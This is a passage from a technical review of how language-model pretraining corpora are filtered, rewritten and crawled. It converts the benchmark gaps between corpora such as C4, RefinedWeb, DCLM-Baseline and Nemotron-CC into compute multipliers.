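| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb, which has no trained filter, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so a filter trained on Wikipedia or on Reddit-linked pages seems to have been worse than no filter, although the team's own copy of the RefinedWeb pipeline may not have scored exactly the same. The team also found that human judgments of quality were little use in choosing training text.

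Instructions with answers resemble benchmark questions, so this filter might have worked partly by selecting leaked test material. To check, the team deleted from DCLM-Baseline every passage that matched an MMLU question and one of its answers, then retrained. MMLU accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions don't explain the filter's success. The filter could still favor pages written in the style of a test, a milder effect that this check can't rule out.

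The filter also changed the effect of adding other sources. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific preprints and code, CORE rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 and from 25.1 to 26.5 for RefinedWeb, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline. By this measure, the Pile's approach of mixing in hand-picked sources helped when the web text was poor and stopped helping once it was good. Li and colleagues report that their models are still weak at code and mathematics, which CORE hardly tests, and they added specialized text for both before their largest run.

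Li and colleagues could only judge a set of examples by filtering a corpus with it and training a model on the result. Wang and colleagues, at the company ModelBest and Tsinghua University, looked for a test that needed less compute. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model once on 1.1 trillion tokens. To test a candidate text, they continued training that model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate. They judged the candidate good if the model's scores rose more than they did with the usual mixture. Each test took about 110 H100 hours, compared with 1,200 for training such a model on 100 billion tokens from scratch.

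The examples that passed were web pages with high grades, OpenHermes and ELI5, real textbooks, textbook-like material written by language models, and pages from a targeted crawl. The ordinary examples came from several corpora rather than one. A fastText classifier trained on these examples, 600,000 documents in total, could process 15 trillion tokens in about 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 processors and no GPU.

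In the 100-billion-token test, the average score over nine English benchmarks was 42.3 for FineWeb, 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 for Ultra-FineWeb. Ultra-FineWeb scored 2.1 points higher than FineWeb on CommonsenseQA, where FineWeb-Edu did not improve on FineWeb. The team then applied the classifier to a sample of DCLM's raw pool, where the gain over unfiltered text was 1.7 points, compared with 3.6 on FineWeb.

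Retraining the classifier on its own output raised the average from 44.8 to 45.9 the first time, then lowered it to 45.7 the second time. The paper also projects that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens would reach 85.6% on MMLU with Ultra-FineWeb, against 70.8% with the team's usual high-quality text. Nobody trained that model, and the projections are based on the losses of 36 models with at most 800 million parameters, so they deserve little weight.

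### Keeping more of the text

Strict filters leave little text to train on. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline also contain many near-copies, because neither team deduplicated across the whole corpus. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that FineWeb-Edu has about 0.2 trillion tokens of distinct text and DCLM-Baseline about 1 trillion. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens, and earlier research had found that text loses value after about four repetitions. The Nvidia team aimed to supply several times as much text as these corpora at the same quality.

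The Nemotron-CC paper first examined what the earlier steps had discarded. On 13 crawls, it compared two text extraction tools, with and without the usual rule-based filters, and counted the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as high quality. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens from each variant.

| Extraction and rules | Tokens in 13 crawls | Good tokens | MMLU | Average of other tests |
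|---|---|---|---|---|
| trafilatura, rules applied | 994 billion | 80 billion | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| jusText, rules applied | 1,380 billion | 104 billion | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| jusText, no rules | 1,804 billion | 127 billion | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| jusText, rules applied only to the other pages | not reported | 127 billion | 57.5 | 60.6 |

The filtering rules had been deleting 18% of the good tokens. Lifting them only for good pages gave the best MMLU score, so Nemotron-CC does that. Scores on the other tests hardly changed, and the team reports only one run per variant, so the firmest result here is that the dataset gained nearly 60% more good text with no visible loss in test scores.

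Classifiers were the next source of lost text. Filtering with either the FineWeb-Edu or the DCLM classifier improves models, but the two select mostly different pages. Su and colleagues compared the pages that each classifier rated as high quality in a single crawl. Of the pages chosen by either, 10% were chosen by both, 35% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone and 54% by the DCLM classifier alone.

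Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers. Two use the FineWeb-Edu method, with grades from Mixtral 8x22B and from Nvidia's own Nemotron-4 340B in place of Llama 3's. The third is DCLM's fastText classifier. The team left out the original FineWeb-Edu classifier because of the license on Llama 3's output. Each classifier ranks all pages and sorts them into 20 equal buckets, numbered 0 to 19, and a page's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers:

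score = max(b₁, b₂, b₃)

Each page's score is the highest of its three bucket numbers, so a page in buckets 4, 11 and 19 scores 19. The top bucket would hold 5% of the pages if the three classifiers always agreed, and 15% if they never agreed on the best pages. It ended up with 12.6% of the tokens, so the classifiers seldom agreed on the best pages.

A classifier's ranking of text may not match the text's effect on a model, so the Nemotron-CC team measured that effect directly. For each of the 20 buckets, it took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% trained and continued training it on 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that bucket. It then regrouped the buckets into five levels based on the average score across nine benchmarks.

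| Level | Buckets | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 billion | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 billion | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12 to 17 | 2,023 billion | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7 to 11 | 894 billion | 20.4% |
| Low | 0 to 6 | 402 billion | 9.2% |

The published files are divided by level, so developers can choose their own proportions.

To test the combination, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens with the good pages that each classifier had found in 13 crawls.

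| Classifier | Share of tokens rated good | MMLU | Average of nine other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Grades from Mixtral | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Grades from Nemotron-4 | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| All three combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The combined filter leads on both scores, but its lead over DCLM's classifier on the nine tests comes entirely from Social IQA, a test about social situations, where the DCLM model scored 33.9 and the combined-filter model 45.7. On the other eight tests, the DCLM model was slightly ahead, 61.5 to 61.1. The combination clearly did more than double the amount of text at about the same quality.

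Wang and colleagues tried the opposite, keeping only pages that several classifiers had all chosen. This raised their English average from 45.9 to 46.3, with gains on science and knowledge questions and losses of 1.4 points on HellaSwag and 2.5 on PIQA. Such a narrow selection can work for a short training run, which never exhausts the text, but not for the runs of many trillions of tokens that Su and colleagues were building for. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, and it scored five points higher on MMLU than Llama 3.1 8B.

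*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes another drawback of narrow selection. Pages with high quality scores tend to be similar in meaning, and in the paper's tests, models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Ultra-FineWeb or a DCLM-style selection improved quickly at first and then plateaued. A corpus selected only for variety did worse than unfiltered FineWeb because it left out too many good pages.

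The team therefore scored whole sets of pages for both quality and variety. The quality of a set is the average classifier score of its pages. Its variety can be measured in several ways, such as the average dissimilarity between pairs of pages. Selection is slow because a page's contribution to variety depends on which other pages are in the set. Repeatedly adding the best remaining page took up to 78 hours for a pool of only 100,000 pages.

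The team's method, DATAMASK, replaces this with trial and error:

1. Give every page i a number Lᵢ, which makes its chance of selection proportional to e^Lᵢ.
2. Draw several sets of pages at random according to these chances.
3. Score each set for quality and variety.
4. Raise Lᵢ for pages in sets that scored above the average, lower it for pages in sets that scored below, and repeat.

This cut the selection time by 98.9% and made it practical to pick 1.5 trillion tokens out of FineWeb's 15 trillion. Fan and colleagues trained models on hundreds of billions of tokens and tested them on 12 tasks. They report a gain of 3.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9% for a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The average improvement was 2.6% over FineWeb but only 0.7% over the best competing selection, so a quality filter alone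 already provided most of the benefit.

### Rewriting pages

Besides filtering existing pages, Su and colleagues had Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter language model, write new versions of them. Pratyush Maini and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a fairly small model is good enough for this, because it only has to restate the page, not supply its own knowledge.

The Nemotron-CC team rewrote low-quality pages to improve them, using a single prompt that asked for the style of Wikipedia. It rewrote high-quality pages to get more training text from them, using that prompt and four others.

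| Prompt | Input | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | Low level | 336 billion |
| Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | High level | 373 billion |
| Write varied questions with answers | High level | 500 billion |
| Distill into a short, clear passage | High level | 158 billion |
| Extract the knowledge, drop the rest | High level | 304 billion |
| List the key facts | High level | 203 billion |

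The model tended to drop detail from long passages, so the team split pages into pieces, with a maximum length of 512 to 2,000 tokens depending on the prompt. The team then discarded unfinished or very short outputs and removed openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". It appended the questions and answers to the passage they came from, so part of that output is original text. The team did not rewrite the medium-quality levels, which hold most of the corpus, because it lacked the time and computing resources.

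The team tested the rewriting with two pairs of 8-billion-parameter models, each model trained on 1 trillion tokens. In the pair whose training data included low-quality pages, replacing those pages with their rewritten versions raised the average score by 1.5 points. CommonsenseQA improved from 36.9 to 41.6, but MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. The team suspects that errors introduced by the rewriting caused some of the drops, but it did not check the new text for accuracy.

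The other pair used eight copies of the high-quality pages. Replacing four of them with rewritten versions gained 0.9 points on average and 0.2 on MMLU. Selection had a larger effect on both measures in the same experiment. The mixture with more high-quality pages and no rewriting scored 3.3 points higher on average than the mixture with low-quality pages, and 5.2 points higher on MMLU.

Rewriting every word also takes a lot of compute, and the model can change facts in the text. *UltraX* (July 2026) limits both problems by having a model output only a list of edits. A large model first writes cleaned versions of sample pages, and a program works out which edits turn each original into its cleaned version. A 0.6-billion-parameter model then learns to produce such lists. It can keep a page, delete it, remove a range of lines, replace a phrase within a line or add a line, and an ordinary program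 carries out the edits.

The UltraX team edited 20-billion-token samples of five corpora and trained 1-billion-parameter models on them. Editing raised the average score over ten benchmarks for all five corpora, including from 45.1 to 46.1 on FineWeb and from 47.5 to 48.1 on Ultra-FineWeb. The model trained on edited FineWeb text passed the final score of the model trained on unedited text after 16 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, a compute multiplier of at least 1.25. Most of the improvement came from editing low-scoring pages. Editing only the lower-scoring 78.5% of the FineWeb sample gave an average of up to 45.8, while editing only the higher-scoring part gave at most 45.4.

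*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also replaced the extraction tool and the rules. Another reason to distrust rules was that a large language model rated many of the pages that common rules delete as worth keeping, from 31% to 65% depending on the rule.

ReScraper is also a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It takes all the visible text of a page, with the lines numbered, removes menus and other clutter, and then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites what is left. The Carnegie Mellon team trained it on the output of three existing models, one each for removing clutter, cleaning and rewriting. If the cleaning model labeled a page for deletion but the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave it a grade of at least 1, the team relabeled the page for rewriting.

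The test started from 18 million Common Crawl pages, or 17.7 billion tokens, and used three sizes of model.

| Method (CORE score) | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| FineWeb's rules | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| UltraX | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| ReScraper | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

Among the rule sets, FineWeb's was the best for the smallest model but worse than no cleaning for the largest. ReScraper scored highest at every size, by about one point. At the middle size, its score fell by 4.5 points without clutter removal, 2.4 without deletion, 2.1 without rewriting and 0.7 without line editing.

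Yu and colleagues did not test ReScraper against a trained quality filter. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from DCLM-Baseline scored 31.1, well above ReScraper's 27.3. But DCLM's filter selected from trillions of tokens, while ReScraper's 7.4 billion surviving tokens had to be repeated about four times. The ReScraper experiment is closer to the situation of a developer who is short of text and can hardly delete 90% of the pages.

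### Choosing what to crawl

All of these methods work on pages that Common Crawl has already fetched. A crawler with a limited budget must also decide which pages to fetch, and Common Crawl chooses them largely by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to other sites through links. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, examined how well this method finds pages that pretraining filters would keep.

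He ran ten classifiers on 3 million documents from about 530,000 hosts, which are individual sites. For each classifier he split the variance of the scores into a part between hosts and a part within them:

share between hosts = σ²between / (σ²between + σ²within)

Differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page quality, so a few pages from a site are a useful sample of the rest. The quality of three sampled pages had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the quality of the site's other pages, and the correlation leveled off after 15 to 20 pages.

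In a simulation, Ostendorff fetched three pages from every site, scored them, and then fully crawled the sites with the best samples. With a small budget, this yielded up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same depth, but the advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Using centrality to set each site's crawl depth barely improved on a uniform crawl.

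Ostendorff also estimates that each crawl he examined missed tens of millions of good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew. This assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. He counted a page as good if a classifier scored it highly, and he trained no language model on the result. The closest evidence on how such pages affect model performance comes from Craw4LLM, a 2025 project that fetched pages in order of their classifier scores. Ostendorff reports that models trained on its crawl reached 95.3% of the performance possible with an ideal crawl, compared with 78.1% for a random one.

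## Comparisons that hold the model recipe fixed

Most of the experiments described so far compare a new corpus with one or two older ones, and each team used its own model recipe, token budget and benchmarks. RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile therefore can't be added to Ultra-FineWeb's lead over FineWeb. Li and colleagues built the DCLM testbed to compare corpora directly, by training the same models with the same code on each one so that only the text differs.

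### The DCLM testbed

A researcher using the testbed picks a scale, prepares a corpus, trains a model on it with the supplied code, and scores the model on 53 tests. The researcher may not change the training or evaluation code, and may use the test data only to check for leaks.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs | H100 hours | Text to select from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469 billion tokens |
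| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 1B-5x | 1.4 billion | 144 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1,200 | 8.20 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

"1x" means 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla rule, and "5x" means five times that. The last column gives the size of the fixed random sample of Common Crawl from which anyone testing a filter must choose pages. The sample is smaller at smaller scales. Without this limit, someone testing a filter at the smallest scale could keep less than 0.1% of the 15.7-trillion-token sample, and a filter that strict would leave too little text for a training run of trillions of tokens.

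The model is an ordinary Transformer. Li and colleagues fixed its settings separately for each scale, so the recipe is identical across corpora but differs slightly between small and large models. They ran 416 experiments, some of them at an extra scale of 2.8 billion parameters and 56 billion tokens, which takes 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs per run.

### Scores for six corpora

Li and colleagues tested C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu, their own DCLM-Baseline, and two corpora that mix Common Crawl text with sources such as Wikipedia, books and papers. These two are RedPajama, an open imitation of the training mixture behind Meta's first Llama model, and Dolma, a 3-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute for AI.

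The paper gives two sets of CORE scores for the 7B-1x scale because the team changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The team ran its early experiments at 0.0003. In a later search, it found that 0.002 worked much better and used that rate, with a matching change to one other setting, for its remaining runs at this size.

| Corpus | CORE, early learning rate | CORE, tuned learning rate | Gain from tuning |
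|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 2.9 |
| Dolma | 35.0 | 38.2 | 3.2 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 | 37.8 | 2.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 | 39.7 | 2.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 41.0 | 44.1 or 44.8 | 3.1 or 3.8 |

DCLM-Baseline's scores of 41.0 and 44.1 therefore come from the same selection of pages under two recipes. The paper's main comparison of models gives 44.1 for the tuned run, but its appendix gives 44.8. Two neighboring settings in the learning-rate search produced these two scores, so the difference probably comes from the setting. The calculations below use 44.8 because it appears in the same list as the tuned scores for the other corpora.

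Tuning raised every corpus's score by about three points, and only Dolma and RedPajama traded places in the ranking. This supports the testbed's premise that dataset rankings depend little on the recipe. But a better recipe can easily be mistaken for better data, since the gain from tuning the learning rate was about as large as the gap between C4 and RefinedWeb, which were released almost four years apart.

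Other developers' models show the same problem. According to the DCLM paper, Together's 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model scored 39.4 after training on 1 trillion tokens. In the testbed, a model of about that size scored 37.8 after training on 138 billion tokens of RedPajama. Together's model scored only 1.6 points higher with seven times as much text, so much of the difference between published models must come from how developers trained them.

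With the tuned recipes, the CORE scores at four scales are as follows.

| Corpus | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 13.1 | 23.7 | 30.5 | 37.1 |
| RedPajama | 15.4 | 25.7 | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Dolma | 13.6 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 38.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 18.3 | 26.6 | not reported | 38.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 15.1 | 25.1 | 33.2 | 39.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 18.0 | 30.2 | 37.1 | 44.8 |

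Elsewhere, the paper reports 31.1 for DCLM-Baseline at 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, using a subset that the team made with an earlier version of its classifier and pool.

### Converting the scores to compute

Li and colleagues do not convert these gaps into compute multipliers. The conversion below is arithmetic on their published scores.

Between 2.4 × 10²⁰ and 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, CORE rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. For any one corpus, the slope k, in points per tenfold increase in compute, is

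k = (S₂ − S₁) / log₁₀(C₂/C₁)

where S₁ and S₂ are the scores at the smaller budget C₁ and the larger budget C₂. The larger budget is 23.75 times the smaller, and the logarithm of 23.75 is 1.376.

- C4: (37.1 − 23.7) / 1.376 = 9.7 points per tenfold
- RefinedWeb: (39.7 − 25.1) / 1.376 = 10.6
- DCLM-Baseline: (44.8 − 30.2) / 1.376 = 10.6

The C4 model scores 37.1 at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The DCLM-Baseline line starts at 30.2 and rises 10.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, so gaining the 6.9 points needed to match C4 takes 0.65 of a factor of ten on a log scale, or 4.5 times the starting budget. DCLM-Baseline therefore reaches 37.1 at 1.07 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The C4 budget is 5.3 times as large, which is the multiplier for this pair. The other two pairs work the same way.

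| Change of corpus | Score to match | Compute on the old corpus | Compute on the new corpus | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 to RefinedWeb | 37.1 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline | 39.7 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.0 |
| C4 to DCLM-Baseline | 37.1 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1.07 × 10²¹ | 5.3 |

The runs at 2.8 billion parameters allow a check on the multiplier without a fitted line. The DCLM-Baseline model scored 37.1 with 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the larger C4 model used 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs to reach the same score, which gives a multiplier of 6.1. The two models also had similar averages over all 53 tests, which include mathematics and law, at 20.0 for DCLM-Baseline and 19.8 for C4.

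At this scale, switching from C4 to DCLM-Baseline had the same effect as increasing training compute five to six times. At 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the C4 model scored 25.5% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and the DCLM-Baseline model scored 42.2%. A compute multiplier for MMLU can't be calculated from these runs because the C4 model's score had not begun to rise, so they don't show how much compute it would need to reach 42.2%.

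### Why some estimates are near ten

Gundlach and colleagues read the DCLM study as claiming a tenfold efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline, with most older web corpora within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs.

The scores support the statement about older corpora. At each of the four scales, the best and worst of C4, RedPajama, Dolma and RefinedWeb scored 2.1 to 2.7 points apart, a difference roughly equivalent to using 1.5 to 2.2 times the compute.

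The tenfold figure is higher than the matched runs support. Li and colleagues highlight savings of 6.6 and 7 times, both measured against Llama models, which Meta trained with a different recipe. One way to arrive at ten is to mix the two learning rates. DCLM-Baseline scores 44.1 at the tuned rate and C4 scores 34.2 at the early rate, a gap of 9.9 points that gives a multiplier between 9 and 11, depending on which corpus's slope is used. About three of those points come from the learning rate. At the early rate for both corpora, the gap is 6.8 points and the multiplier is between 4 and 5, if the slopes from the tuned runs apply.

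Comparisons with other developers' models also inflate the apparent gain from better data. Falcon 7B, which the Technology Innovation Institute trained on about 1 trillion tokens, mostly from RefinedWeb, had a CORE score of 44.1. The DCLM-Baseline model slightly exceeded that score after 138 billion tokens, about a seventh as many. In the fixed-recipe comparison, however, DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over RefinedWeb is only about 3. The rest of the sevenfold difference may come from the recipe or from Falcon's much longer training, which uses compute less efficiently by the Chinchilla rule because it adds tokens without making the model larger.

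### How much the slope and the scale matter

The multiplier is exponential in the score gap, so small errors in the slope or the gap make a large difference. For two corpora whose lines are parallel,

f = 10^(gap/k)

The slopes for the three main corpora range from 8.3 to 13.7 points per tenfold increase in compute between neighboring scales in the table above. The next table applies three slopes to the gaps at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

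| Points per tenfold compute | C4 to RefinedWeb (gap 2.6) | RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline (gap 5.1) | C4 to DCLM-Baseline (gap 7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Benchmark noise adds to this uncertainty. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary across random seeds. At a slope of 10, an error of one point in the gap changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.26. For C4 and RefinedWeb, that alone widens the estimate to between 1.4 and 2.3.

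DCLM-Baseline's advantage over C4 also seems to grow with scale. For each DCLM-Baseline run, the next table gives an estimate of the compute needed to match it by training on C4 or RefinedWeb, interpolated between neighboring runs on those corpora.

| DCLM-Baseline run | Score | Multiplier over RefinedWeb | Multiplier over C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 18.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 30.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
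| 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 37.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 5.7 × 10²¹ | 44.8 | about 3 to 4, extrapolated | about 6 to 8, extrapolated |

No C4 or RefinedWeb run reached 44.8, so the last row comes from extending their lines past the largest run. The lower figure in each range uses the average slope, and the higher figure uses the flatter slope between the two largest scales.

The rise is consistent with theoretical work, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, in which data has a large effect on how fast a model improves with compute. Part of the rise could also come from the testbed's design. Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter models on an early version of DCLM-Baseline, so the largest runs may slightly favor that corpus. The gap between C4 and DCLM-Baseline was 6.8 points before this tuning and 7.7 after.

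FineWeb-Edu shows the opposite trend. At the smallest scale, its model scored 18.3, the highest of the six corpora, and RefinedWeb would have needed about 2.2 times the compute to match it. At 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, it scored a point below RefinedWeb, so its compute multiplier over RefinedWeb fell below 1. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have ranked FineWeb-Edu above DCLM-Baseline, although Li and colleagues found that small-scale rankings usually carry over to larger scales.

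### The rate of improvement

C4 came out in October 2019, RefinedWeb in June 2023 and DCLM-Baseline in June 2024. Dividing the multipliers by the time between releases shows slow improvement from C4 to RefinedWeb and fast improvement from RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline.

| Period | Length | Multiplier | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 to RefinedWeb | 3 years 8 months | 1.8 to 2.1 | 17% to 22% |
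| RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline | 1 year | about 3 | about 200% |
| C4 to DCLM-Baseline | 4 years 8 months | 5.3 to 6.1 | 43% to 47% |

The higher figures for C4 come from using the 2.8-billion-parameter runs in place of the straight line.

The slow rate understates the value of RefinedWeb, whose main advantage over C4 was its size. The testbed doesn't measure this advantage because a run of 138 billion tokens fits inside C4. Developers who needed trillions of tokens would have had to repeat C4 many times, so RefinedWeb was worth more to them than 1.8 times the compute.

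The jump in 2024 coincided with the arrival of large corpora built with trained filters, but the filters explain only part of it. In the testbed, at 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the public RefinedWeb corpus scored 25.1. When Li and colleagues applied RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication to their own text, the result scored 27.5, and adding the fastText filter raised this to 30.2. At 10.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, rebuilding the corpus had the same effect as using 1.7 times the compute, and filtering it had the same effect as another 1.8 times. It isn't clear why the rebuilt corpus was better. The extraction tool is unlikely to be the reason, because RefinedWeb's tool scored slightly higher than DCLM's in the team's own test.

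Trained filters also predate 2024, and FineWeb-Edu, which uses one, did not beat RefinedWeb at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. DCLM's own classifier barely beat RefinedWeb when trained with GPT-3's choice of positive examples. Much of the jump therefore came from finding better examples for an old kind of classifier, and one such discovery is poor evidence for a steady yearly rate of improvement.

### Comparisons at a single scale

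Su and colleagues compared Nemotron-CC with DCLM-Baseline by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Each run used about 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly eight times the budget of a 7B-1x run. In every run, 73% of the tokens came from the corpus under test, and the other 27% came from the same mixture of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia.

| Web text | MMLU | Average of ten tests, including MMLU |
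|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all levels | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Models trained on the full Nemotron-CC corpus score nearly the same as those trained on DCLM-Baseline, which fits the corpus's purpose of supplying more text at similar quality. Models trained on the high-quality subset lead by 3.1 points on average and 5.6 on MMLU. More than a third of the average lead comes from CommonsenseQA. A quarter of the training text was the same in every run, so the gap would probably have been wider if all of the text had varied.

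These scores alone do not give a compute multiplier, because calculating one requires knowing how much scores rise with compute, which takes runs at two or more budgets. If the ten-test average rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 3.1-point lead is worth 2.0 times the compute, and if it rises 5 points, the same lead is worth 4.2 times.

Runs in the DCLM paper can be used to convert Nemotron-CC's 5.6-point MMLU lead into compute, but the result depends heavily on which pair of runs sets the slope. Doubling the training text of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from 138 billion to 276 billion tokens raised MMLU from 42.2% to 51.9%, or about 32 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that slope, the lead is equivalent to 1.5 times the compute. Going from 276 billion to 2.6 trillion tokens raised MMLU by a further 11.8 points, or about 12 points per tenfold increase, which makes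 the lead equivalent to 2.9 times the compute.

Even the lower slope is unreliable, because the longest DCLM run ended with a phase that used a lower learning rate and a mixture with 30% mathematical text, and MMLU rose from about 52% to about 63% during that phase. Su and colleagues also used a different recipe and mixture of text. These results support only a rough estimate. A model trained on the high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC probably needed less compute than one trained on DCLM-Baseline to reach the same scores on these tests, by a factor that could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.

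Hugging Face made another single-scale comparison while choosing data for its small SmolLM2 models. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU, ARC and the elementary science test OpenBookQA, while models trained on the same amount of DCLM-Baseline scored higher on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. On each test, models trained on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline scored close to those trained on the better corpus.

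This partly contradicts results from the DCLM testbed, where DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU and FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%, both at 276 billion tokens. The two groups used different recipes and test software, so their results can't show which corpus is better for MMLU in general. A multiplier of DCLM-Baseline over FineWeb-Edu would be above 1 in one group's experiments and below 1 in the other's.

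The choice of tests also affects whether a comparison detects a difference between corpora. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) used one recipe to train 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of several open corpora. The project first checked that recipe against Hugging Face's published models, which were trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and matched or beat them with 50 billion fewer tokens. This makes it less likely that a badly tuned recipe distorted the ranking. Some of the 11 tests, including ARC, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, ranked the corpora clearly, but others gave too little signal to separate them. Averaging both kinds makes the gap between two corpora look smaller.

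Ultra-FineWeb has less like-for-like evidence. Wang and colleagues compared it with FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, in English only, at about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. It led FineWeb by 3.6 points, which is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute if scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 5.2 times if they rise 5 points. In the later UltraX experiments, the lead was 2.4 points with about a sixth of the compute, but those experiments averaged a different set of tests, so the two results do not show how the lead changes with compute.

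Measuring Ultra-FineWeb against C4 directly requires training runs on both corpora at several budgets with the same recipe. FineWeb-Edu appears in both sets of experiments, but using it to link Ultra-FineWeb to the older corpora would multiply gains measured on different benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu's standing against RefinedWeb in the DCLM testbed also reverses between the smallest and largest models. Gundlach and colleagues cite Patel and Han's 2026 experiment as a sign that Ultra-FineWeb may have a larger effect than the corpora in the DCLM study.

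## The 2026 experiment that crossed each year's data with each year's model recipe

The DCLM testbed uses one recipe for every corpus, so it can't measure how much recipes improved over the same years. Patel and Han varied both in an experiment they published as a blog post in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public corpus, trained small models on the combinations, and converted the differences in score into compute.

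Epoch AI had already suggested that most software progress might come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for it. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, had argued much the same in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel took this view in a June 2026 post, *The sample efficiency black hole*. He noted that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks followers catch up quickly because they can copy data through a rival's public interface but can't copy training tricks that way. That argument is indirect, and the experiment was an attempt to measure how much of the progress came from data.

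### The setup

The seven recipes run from GPT-2 for 2019 to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 for 2025, and each includes the publicly known improvements of its time. Over that period, developers changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the way a model represents word order, the normalization that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range, and the starting values of the parameters. The seven corpora run from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb, which makes 49 combinations of recipe and corpus.

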